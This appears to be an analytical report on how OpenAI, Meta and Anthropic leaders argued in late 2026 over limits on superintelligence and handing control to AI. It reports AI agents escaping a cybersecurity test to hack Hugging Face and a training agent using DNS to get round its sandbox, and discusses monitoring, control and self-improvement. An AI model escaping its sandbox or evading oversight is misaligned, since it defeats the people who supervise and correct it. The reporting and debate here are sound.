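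Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but a perplexity score of 0.76 doesn't show how far a model is ahead of a good mathematician or whether a human supervisor can follow what it does. To turn perplexity into a limit on superintelligence, researchers would have to test what models at each score can do and how well people can monitor them. Pachocki's list of models and abilities is a start on the first of these tests.

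### The September pause

Altman and Brockman pointed to a September pause, OpenAI's second in three months, as evidence that the company had already put safety ahead of speed. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Brockman said at DealBook that a quarter of the engineers working on OpenAI's production systems had temporarily stopped building features to work on safety.

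Pachocki was calling for limits well before the perplexity post. On 9 September, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that he thought labs might have to slow down as monitoring became less reliable. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff, to be coordinated with rival labs.

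OpenAI ended up pausing by itself. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training to look up information found a gap in the restrictions on its test environment. It could not open a search engine directly, so it used DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training its newest generation of models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened, even though that run already penalised such behaviour, and planned to start a new one with more safeguards.

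The incident supports OpenAI's claim that limits should come early, because a model that was not a superintelligence still did something its developers had tried to prevent. The monitoring also worked within minutes, which supports tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor their models.

Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is credible because OpenAI had already used computing power on the run it abandoned. But the pause covered only internal development, and customers could use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services throughout. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones. Chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers instead. By 18 November OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra,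 which it may have trained mostly before the pause. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI was ready to give its competitors time, and suspected that publicity played a part. The pause probably did set OpenAI back modestly, though only OpenAI could measure by how much.

On 25 November Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Altman and Brockman published their post five days later. The pause is their best answer to that charge, because OpenAI temporarily changed what it was building.

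Altman and Brockman also see the pause as a reason for shared rules. A lab that stops alone falls behind the others, but no lab loses its place if they all stop at the same threshold. A lab that secretly kept training would still gain on all the others at once, so the rules would need someone to check the labs and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. They did not say who would do the checking or what the penalty would be.

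OpenAI had given part of an answer in October, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for agreement among the labs together with government measures to change their incentives and make monitoring easier. It also asked for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release. An evaluation before release would come too late to enforce a limit on training, because the lab would already have trained the model. The company promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon".

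## Meta's position: Alexandr Wang's warning against a handover

On Sunday 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Alexandr Wang posted an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Like them, he opposed a handover, but he wrote mostly about how close superintelligence is and proposed no specific limit on it. A competitor's mathematical proof prompted the essay.

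### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude and released it two days earlier. The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, sets essentially the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a known formula. Wang saw the proof as a turning point. He thinks the hypothesis may be the hardest intellectual problem people have ever devised, and that an AI that can help solve it should therefore soon outdo people in nearly every other field.

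Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quoted Wang as calling the atomic bomb "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. Wang also wrote that the discovery came "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand".

Alpöge had written the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of volunteers checked it and announced the result on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs had accepted the proof, and the volunteers had confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar but easier. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, incorrectly reported on 23 November that nobody had checked the proof.

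Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks, which succeeded, and then wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Three days later, a group at Anthropic working with Claude cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines. So when Wang posted, mathematicians knew the proof was correct but could not yet follow most of it.

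This is mildly encouraging for human control, since people verified in a day something that none of them could have read in a year. But they could do this only because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, which experts had already vetted. Nobody has an exact statement of what makes a banking law good, so a finance minister who can't follow an AI's proposed rules has no equivalent program to check them with.

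### From mathematics to AI research

*'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the essay. Wang dated the change to December 2024, when models began to ace the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. By his account, they have since nearly solved coding, become powerful hackers and agents, and advanced from a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis in less than two years.

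Wang expects models to automate AI research next, which he considers far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that they will clearly be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". They would then improve themselves in ways no human researcher could match, and would speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

The speed of progress is strong evidence that models will keep getting better at hard intellectual problems, but weaker evidence that they can take over a whole field of research, because ideas in some fields are also hard to test. While a model working on a proof can try a thousand ideas and quickly discard the bad ones, a model with a good idea for training a larger model may still need thousands of chips for weeks to find out whether it works.

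Wang partly allows for this. He thinks models are already intelligent enough but are held back by a lack of specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Experimentation could be a large obstacle, because some experiments can't be sped up. If doctors want to know whether a vaccine still protects people after five years, they have to wait five years, however clever the AI that designed it. Experiments in AI research run on computers and usually finish much sooner, so Wang's forecast is more plausible for AI research than for medicine. His warning is mainly about AI that improves itself, so it could still hold if the forecast is wrong about medicine.

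### Two things Wang finds hard to imagine

Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

The difference affects what the labs should do. The words "fully unconstrained" allow for slower self-improvement that people could control, perhaps with researchers approving each new model before it helps build its successor. The remark about an AI 1,000 times more capable has no such qualification. If it is right, careful development doesn't help once the AI gets that far, and people would have to stop before then. Altman and Brockman drew roughly that conclusion when they called for limits.

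Wang uses "1,000 times smarter" loosely, to mean an AI that is better than people at persuasion, breaking into computers and predicting what its operators will do. It would need those skills to stop its operators from switching it off. Chess programs have been far better than any human player for decades, but anybody can switch one off because it is only good at chess.

People have often failed to imagine things that later happened, so the difficulty of imagining something is not a strong argument by itself. Some researchers are also trying to describe how control could work. According to Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that people use AI to monitor AI, and that aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from becoming dangerous. Yet Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. His scheme would require a cap on the rate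 of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. This supports Wang on unconstrained self-improvement, because even Barak, who can picture people staying in control, thinks they would have to limit its speed.

Both of Wang's remarks are about what people will be able to do, so his claim about what ought to happen, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover'", doesn't follow from them. The lab employee whom Teslo met would probably agree that nobody can control a superintelligence, and that is why he expects a handover. Alexander could also agree but reply that people don't need to control an AI that is fully aligned with them.

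To get from Wang's premises to a recommendation takes one more step:

1. People could not control an AI 1,000 times more capable than they are.
2. People should not give up control of society.
3. People are able to avoid building such an AI.
4. So they should avoid building it, at least until somebody finds a way to control it.

Without step 3, the most anyone could do about a handover is regret it.

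### The charge of lazy thinking

Wang defended something like step 3 by attacking a "particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", the view that superintelligence is bound to come and people only have to work out how to build it safely. In IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026), the sentence rejecting a handover comes directly after this criticism.

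Wang objects to the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, which would mean nobody has to ask whether to build it. He also objects to the idea that safety is the only problem. If it were, an AI that ran every country without harming anyone would count as a complete success. He thinks much more is at stake, because people in such a world would have lost their agency.

The charge is a little unfair to some of the people it covers. A safety researcher at one lab can't stop the other labs, so it may be sensible for them to assume superintelligence will be built and work on making it safe. That assumption is much harder to defend for someone who runs a lab, because lab leaders together decide how fast the industry moves.

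Wang's own position on inevitability is also not entirely clear. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the scientific and technical problems of making models more capable are likely solved. After readers reacted with alarm, he added, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable". He may mean that people can still choose not to build superintelligence, or only that they can choose a better way of building it. The second reading fits the title of his essay and his job running Meta Superintelligence Labs. But it supports only a weaker form of step 3, and people would still need some way to control the superintelligence that arrives.

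Wang's requests to the industry are consistent with both readings. He wants companies to build technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", and strongly believes that they can. He expects this to require the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from the "default path". He says companies should work on safety, alignment and security, and also think through how to progress thoughtfully. An engineer could not tell from this what to do differently. Kanchwala noticed that Wang doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path.

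### What Meta offered

The essay contains no commitment by Meta, though Wang came closer to one when he later answered critics. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" for making each step safe, and he pointed out that it had delayed its Muse model for months. He also cited a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that all labs, including Meta, use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

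The delay is the firmest of these because it has already happened, but it does not oblige Meta to delay again. Zuckerberg's proposal would restrict the activity that worries Wang most, but he addressed it to every lab, which does not commit Meta to following it if the others don't.

The rule also limits the share of computing used for self-improvement rather than the amount, so a lab with a growing budget could follow it and still speed up every year. Lichtenberg reported that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely because of AI infrastructure. If 90% of a $140 billion computing budget served customers, $14 billion would remain for self-improvement, and doubling the budget would double that sum.

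### Personal superintelligence

Meta was emphasizing human agency well before Wang's essay. In July 2025, weeks after Wang joined and about sixteen months before Anthropic's IPO, Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence", an AI that would help each person pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

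In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". In an August essay, which Giella quoted at length, he said he didn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "and much of humanity's relevance" would rush to build it. He called it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He proposed instead to balance power by "delivering superintelligence to everyone".

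Wang adopted Zuckerberg's language of agency and empowerment but warned of a different danger. Zuckerberg, who found it "surprising" that AI developers' discussions were so "filled with doom", worried mainly that a few people or companies would control superintelligence, while Wang worried that nobody would. In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg had reported early signs of Meta's systems improving themselves and welcomed them because they brought superintelligence within sight. By November 2026, Wang thought people probably could not stay in charge if the same process were left unconstrained.

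Meta's answer to Zuckerberg's worry does not obviously answer Wang's. If everyone on Earth had an assistant 1,000 times more capable than its owner, no single company would hold all the power, but each owner would have the problem Wang described, and billions of systems that people can't control are no safer than one. A defender of Meta's approach could reply that the assistants would keep one another in check, as rival states sometimes do. But that would protect people only if enough of the assistants reliably acted for their owners, so the reply assumes that people have already solved much of the control problem.

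Wang feared self-improving AI before he joined Meta. In March 2025, while still at Scale AI, he published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper, which Mowshowitz discussed in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, is best known for the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which countries would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world with AI. But the three also warned that people could lose control if AI systems took over AI research. So the essay's warning about control probably reflects what Wang has believed for some time, while its emphasis on personal empowerment matches what Meta was saying before he wrote it.

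### Reactions

The essay had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, a podcaster and former speechwriter for President Obama, called it "f—ing madness". He wanted elected leaders to do everything possible to stop the frontier labs "from handing over control of humanity to superintelligent machines".

Megyn Kelly, a right-wing podcaster, asked how many such warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked a similar question about regulation. She wants Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and had already supported a bill to limit it. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, thought AI would take over many fields if people followed "the path of least resistance", and that the time to change course was now.

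Like Wang, these people did not defend a handover. But they read his essay as a reason to restrain companies like Meta, whereas he had written it as an appeal to the industry. In his replies, Wang talked about what Meta was doing and wrote that "Leaders and leadership matter more than ever", but Favreau had asked for the decision to belong to people whom voters can remove.

If Wang is right about the danger, Favreau has the better remedy in principle. A law would still bind a company that might drop a voluntary restraint as soon as a competitor got ahead. But Wang thinks that what people do over the next year will have great consequences, and Congress seldom passes a major law on a new technology within a year.

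## Anthropic's position, and whether its rivals described it fairly

Altman and Wang did not name Anthropic when they rejected a handover. Axios named it early on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which reported a "common view" inside the company that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. The article also carries the headline *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Amodei had replied with a long post on X by early afternoon in New York.

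Both titles go much further than the sentence about decision-making. A hospital that lets software adjust patients' insulin doses gives up some decision-making power without anyone there losing free will. In his denial, Amodei quotes the phrase about free will, which was the easier charge to answer.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI systems. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes his next sentence, in which he pointed to hundreds of pages of his own essays. He said a constant theme of these essays was that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and he thought no careful reader could reasonably conclude that he believed otherwise.

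Amodei's main argument, as Castro reported, was a comparison with autocracy. People have long argued that a single ruler can decide faster than a parliament. Amodei answers that even if this is true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

This challenges the weakest assumption in the argument from driving, that people lose nothing important when a better decision-maker takes over. Amodei can grant that an AI might govern more efficiently and still say that people are entitled to govern themselves. But the comparison won't persuade people who oppose autocracy only because autocrats tend to govern badly and enrich themselves, since Alexander's fully aligned AI would supposedly do neither. To reject that AI as well, they would have to value self-government for its own sake.

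Amodei then separated AI that governs society from AI that completes tasks. He wrote that the first is "a terrible idea", according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Altman had used the words "terrible idea" at DealBook a week earlier. Amodei accused Axios of confusing a surrender to AI on the scale of "global governance" with the ordinary fact that better systems can do more of a job by themselves. This accusation appears in a longer version of Axios's follow-up, preserved in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

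Amodei called his view of task automation "mixed". He said that more autonomy for AI in work such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). But if automation destroys jobs too quickly, he said, companies may need to slow or stop some deployments so that people have time to adapt. He added that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand them and stay in charge of them (Ifeng, 2026, *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI*, a Chinese summary of his post). He thought governments, companies, individuals and society as a whole should all take part in settling these questions.

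The rest of the post included a charge that rival executives were engaged in "vibes-based" positioning.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

Amodei's firmest reason for restraint was recursive self-improvement. He argued that if AI systems build their successors with too little human involvement, their abilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to. He therefore wanted to keep meaningful human supervision, but his wording was cautious. "We may want limits", he wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026).

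BNN Bloomberg also quotes a blunter remark from Amodei that day, that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors. He can hardly have meant that Claude should have no part in the work. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and is speeding up the development of the next model. The remark makes sense only if it is about Claude doing the work without people in charge, so the main question is how much people still do. Engineers who read every change Claude proposes are supervising it, though that probably stops being true if they each approve 500 changes in a morning.

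Amodei soon quantified one limit in a follow-up essay, *We must pace the frontier, part 2*. He promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and "a first small step". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found it hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days. The real delay could be shorter, because the promise covers only the newest model and the previous one could continue the research in the meantime.

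The promise shows that Amodei's support for limits is more than talk, but 84 days is very little time for a parliament to act, and elections are years apart.

### Where a task turns into government

Amodei's distinction is clear for cars and cancer drugs but much less clear inside a government office. Suppose a welfare agency lets an AI handle disability claims from application to payment. Each claim is a single task, but after a million of them the AI has in practice decided who counts as disabled.

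His insistence on democratic processes partly answers this. A parliament could write the criteria, let claimants appeal to a human judge and cancel the system if it performed badly. As long as those powers are real, the AI is doing a job for the government. If the agency had dismissed everyone who could assess a claim, parliament could still legally cancel the system but couldn't do so in practice.

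The case is harder if a majority votes to put an AI permanently in charge of the national budget. The vote would be legitimate, but it would take self-determination away from everyone who votes later. Amodei wants to protect both legitimacy and self-determination, and here they conflict. He has called AI government a terrible idea, which suggests he would side with the later voters.

Drift doesn't require a vote. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that in five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might still hold every office in that world. Amodei's best response to this danger is his remark that people may want to keep doing things AI does better. Acting on it would be harder than it sounds, because keeping people competent costs money that a competitor may not spend.

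### The four remarks

BNN Bloomberg pointed out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Mills had cited four of them, under the headings safety, defence, education and writing. If any of them calls for AI to govern, Amodei's claim about what careful readers would conclude is wrong.

The remark most often repeated comes from a February 2026 interview with the New York Times, in which Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI if a case is "life-critical" or "safety-critical". This is a strong recommendation. Engineers use those adjectives for systems that can kill people when they fail, such as brakes, pacemakers and aircraft controls. Read that way, the remark is about tasks, and it is the familiar argument about self-driving cars. This reading also fits Mills's note that Amodei thought society would need time to adapt, since people have to adapt to driverless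 cars.

But he did not say where the category ends. Deciding which patient gets the last intensive care bed is also life-critical, and so is deciding whether to send armed police to a house. Both decisions require judging whose interests come first, and people disagree about that. Someone who took the sentence literally could apply it to many government decisions.

Mills named Amodei first among those who consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse a better decision-maker. That is a fair account of Amodei's view of some life-saving tasks, but he had rejected it as a general principle. Mills's own article reports that Amodei expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some where an AI would decide better.

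The defence remark comes from a CBS interview in the same month. Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. At the time, Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use Claude for such weapons, and Amodei was explaining why. He considered existing AI far too unreliable for them, and he asked who would oversee a large force of drones with no human soldiers in it. Ball developed a similar concern later in the year, about soldiers' ability to refuse an order. Mills's summary keeps the condition about adversaries but omits that Amodei made the concession while turning the Pentagon down.

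Firing a weapon is a task under almost any definition, though it is the task closest to the core of state power. An elected government could still choose the war and the targets. Critics should worry more about the reasoning, because "we may need it if our enemies have it" applies to many things besides drones. If a rival country let AI run its economy and grew twice as fast, the same reasoning would justify copying it. Amodei's later rule against trading self-determination for security would block that step, but he would then have to explain why the rule allows the drones.

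Mills listed the third remark under education, but it is about laboratory research. In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman how AI might change biology. He thought AI systems would at first work like graduate students who are given a project by a professor. Eventually, he said, they "will be the PIs" (principal investigators, the scientists who run labs) and will give orders to people and to other AI systems. Amodei was predicting how research will work, but Mills presented this as a recommendation, writing near the top of the article that Amodei had said AI "should oversee research".

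In 2024 Amodei described AIs leading research, at least in biology, without saying that this might need limits. In 2026 he added that qualification for AI research. An AI that runs a biology lab has authority over its staff but not over society, and whoever funds the lab can close it. The arrangement matters more if the lab is Anthropic, because the AI could then be leading research on its own successors and giving orders to the human researchers.

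Of the four passages, only the one from "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's 2024 essay on how AI could go well, comes close to government. It appears in the last part, on work and meaning, where he asks how people will get an income once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply. He lists several possibilities, including a large universal basic income. In another, AI systems would run a capitalist economy and distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment "derived from human values". He adds that all these ideas could have plenty of problems and that society will have to work out an answer together.

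Taken by itself, the AI-run economy would hand control to AI. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, and people who depended on AI for their income would find it hard to overrule it. Amodei did not recommend such an economy, and Mills correctly called it "one possible future economy", but Amodei didn't present it as a warning either. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026), his January essay about AI's risks, describes the earlier essay as "the dream of a civilization that had made it through to adulthood". A critic can reasonably ask why that dream included AI deciding people's incomes.

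In the January essay he also wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to wield it. The danger he described was that people would misuse the power they received, which suggests he did not think they were about to give it away.

None of the four remarks is a claim that AI should govern society. Two are about tasks, one is a conditional concession about weapons, and one is about the possibility of AI controlling income. They support Mills's narrower wording about "some decision-making power", but so would the public statements of almost anyone who sells AI. Mowshowitz made this point by citing his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes decisions all day.

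### The slide

The most damaging words in the Axios article come from a product vision slide, not from Amodei. Mills reported that the slide, which is several years old and became public through litigation, described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Unlike the four remarks, this phrase is about government, and "ruled" is hard to read as referring to tasks.

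The slide's origin is much less clear. Mills gave neither an exact date nor an author, and a product vision slide could be anything from a plan approved by the founders to one employee's draft. Mowshowitz searched the record for anything that contradicted Amodei's denial, and the closest thing he found was a 2023 slide from a presentation on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. He doubted that it had been through full corporate approval, and said it wasn't Amodei speaking. It is uncertain whether this is the slide Mills described, since a product vision and a safety policy are different subjects.

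The phrase "god in a box" is also peculiar, because it describes a ruler whose subjects keep it locked up. In AI safety, a "boxed" AI is one that its developers have shut off from the outside world so that it can't act on its own. The phrase may have been a joke, or it may have expressed a serious but confused hope that people could have a godlike adviser and remain in control of it. Many people at every frontier lab probably share that hope.

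The slide is decent evidence that somebody at Anthropic once thought in these terms and felt comfortable showing it to colleagues, but it is poor evidence of what the company wants in late 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained about people who discuss AI risk in off-putting, quasi-religious language, so he seems very unlikely to approve this slide now.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

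Claude's constitution is a better guide to company policy. It sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic gives first priority to what it calls broad safety, ahead of Claude's other ethical commitments if they conflict. Broad safety mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Claude may disagree with the people in charge and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not lie to them, sabotage their work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid correction or shutdown.

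This supports Anthropic's spokesperson, who told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But the statement doesn't answer Mills's article, because the spokesperson was talking about an AI taking control and the article was about people handing it over. Someone who looks forward to a handover would also want Claude to obey until people decide on one. Alexander's version of the handover depends on that obedience, because people can't verify that an AI is aligned if it is deceiving them.

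The constitution does address giving control to AI systems, in a passage that neither side of the dispute emphasized. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers granting them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which people should avoid now wherever possible. The constitution's priority on oversight is also meant for the current period of AI development.

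Anthropic's written policy rules out a handover of control to AI for now and leaves the later decision open. This is weaker than Amodei's reply that people should "never" sacrifice self-determination, but it is also far from a plan to hand over control. Someone who opposes handovers on principle could accept the policy, and so could someone who favors one but is willing to wait, which may be why it has caused little argument inside the company.

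Human oversight in the constitution also primarily means oversight by Anthropic. Through its official processes, the company makes the final decisions about how to train and correct Claude. A model that obeyed the constitution perfectly would be under the kind of human control that most worried Altman in August, in which a small number of people give the orders.

### What the staff believe

Mills's evidence about employees comes from unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and Mills described what they said in three ways. At the top of the article, Mills reported a "common view" inside Anthropic that humanity *should* surrender some decisions. Further down, Mills described a consensus only "among some employees", who expect people to give authority to superintelligent systems safely and often think they should. In the longer follow-up that Ya Libnan republished, Mills reported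 only a common belief that AI *will* take over decisions that people now make.

The last of these is a forecast, and Altman could agree with it while working to prevent it from coming true. The second is the most precise, but "a consensus among some employees" means only that some employees agree, and there could be 20 of them or 1,000. Anonymity is normal in this kind of reporting, and employees who contradict their chief executive have good reason to want it, but it prevents readers from telling whether Mills's sources were safety researchers or salespeople, or whether they still work at the company.

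Other evidence makes at least the forecast plausible. Teslo found it unremarkable among people she met in San Francisco, though the lab employee she quoted could work at any of the big labs. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" That fear can as easily lead people to want nobody to build an AI ruler as to prefer a benevolent one.

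Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to continue his work on alignment, is the most prominent insider to dispute Ball's claim. On 19 November, six days before the Axios article, he denied that the silent consensus Ball described existed and disavowed the view himself. The disavowal is good evidence of what Leike thinks, and his work bears directly on what Anthropic builds. His denial is weaker evidence of what others there think, because a senior colleague might not hear about a consensus if it is as silent as Ball says. Still, a view can't be a consensus at Anthropic if one of the company's best-known alignment researchers rejects it in public.

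Axios stands by the report. Its spokesperson told Castro that the article "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The article as first published had one sentence on that response, although Mills wrote a separate article about Amodei's post the same day. The post doesn't disprove what the sources said about their colleagues, since Amodei can speak with authority about his own beliefs but not about those of several thousand employees.

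### Whether to believe the denial

On 4 December Mowshowitz confirmed that the reply matched Amodei's other public statements and called the view behind it consistent. He added that this was true as far as he or Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, knew. Using the accused company's model to help with the search is not ideal, but Mowshowitz has followed Amodei's writing closely for years and often criticizes Anthropic.

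Williams disagreed the next day, in an essay with "I don't believe him" in its title. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and finds much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. One such statement, Tom Brown's mention of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, was already in circulation. Williams also points out that the public strongly dislikes the idea. That gives Amodei a motive to deny supporting it, whatever he believes.

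Amodei does have the motive, but he would have it even if he were telling the truth. To show that he isn't, Williams needs evidence in Amodei's own words, and the remarks that Axios collected don't provide it. The strongest is Amodei's 2024 description of an AI-run economy, which he offered as one possibility among several. His colleagues' explicit statements are better evidence about them than about him. Those statements would also count against him if he had endorsed them or if they described a plan he was carrying out.

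Williams has a stronger case for doubting the denial made on behalf of Anthropic as a whole. Brown is one of the co-founders who can together outvote the other shareholders on most matters, so his expectations may affect what the company does far more than an ordinary employee's would. A founder can also sincerely oppose a handover while building what makes one likely.

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that a handover is deeply unwanted, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about doing something democratic in the hope that people and wiser AIs will figure it out. Amodei fits this description fairly well. He has said who should decide, through what kind of process, and what they must never give up, but that doesn't settle how people would keep control of a superintelligence once Anthropic has built one, and neither does a 14-day wait. If Mowshowitz is right,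 Anthropic has no plan and Williams is wrong to think it is hiding one, though the outcome could be the same.

Lovely, a journalist who covers the AI industry, has an objection that holds even if the reply is entirely sincere. He thinks a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with a race to build machines that replace people, because nobody voted for the race and nobody would. Companies have always introduced products such as phones without asking voters, and few people think they should have to ask. But Amodei himself expects AI to change society far more than phones did, so he can't easily treat it as an ordinary product. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta, because nobody voted for their part in the race either.

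## Were the statements aimed at Anthropic and timed to its IPO?

When Amodei accused rival executives of positioning, he could have meant that they were criticizing Anthropic, that they had timed their statements to its IPO, or both. The companies were competing long before the IPO, so Altman and Wang could have had Anthropic in mind without caring about the IPO.

Nobody has published a document that shows what either of them intended. The remaining evidence is circumstantial, and it helps only where a campaign and a sincere worry would have left different traces:

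| | Campaign timed to the IPO | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|
| Language | New, appearing shortly before the sale | Already in use months earlier |
| Dates | Close to the sale, on days the speaker picked | Scattered, or following other events |
| Target | Anthropic, by name or unmistakably | The industry, including the speaker's own company |
| Trigger | The sale | Something else |

Some facts, such as Altman and Wang not naming Anthropic, fit both explanations. A careful campaigner would leave the name out, and someone worried about a trend across the industry would have no reason to use it.

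### What Altman had said before

Altman described something close to an accidental handover to AI 16 months before the IPO. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, he listed three ways AI could threaten society. The first two were misuse by bad actors and a takeover by a rogue AI, and he said people were working to prevent both. In the third, people come to rely on systems they can't understand, and without any malice "society can just veer off in a sort of strange direction". The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the third seemed to trouble him most and that he offered no reassurance about it.

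In February 2026 Sam Altman told a summit in India that giving people AI tools would not be enough, because they also need agency and collective power, according to the summary in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. In June he and Pachocki published a note on OpenAI's goals, which TechRadar quoted in the title of its article *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*.

Altman gave a fuller version to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese account of the speech, he warned that people could lose control of the future because AI advances too fast for them to follow it or step in, and that power could become concentrated in one person, company or country. He said the best kind of AI would give people more agency, and that there are many things AI should not automate. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security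 Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), he also told the council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

Amodei addressed the same session and also warned that people could lose control of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), so the warning did not set either company apart. Earlier in September, both chief executives had also called for AI development to slow down, as Huo (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. It would be strange for OpenAI to agree publicly with Anthropic that month if it was planning a campaign against it. However, the calls required little of either company, and ABC News noted that both had released new models since making them.

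In July, 1,134 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a letter that Constantin counts among the forerunners of OpenAI's 30 November proposal. Since people at both companies signed it, the letter can hardly have been one company's attack on the other. But it is evidence of the mood among employees, and only indirect evidence of what Altman believed.

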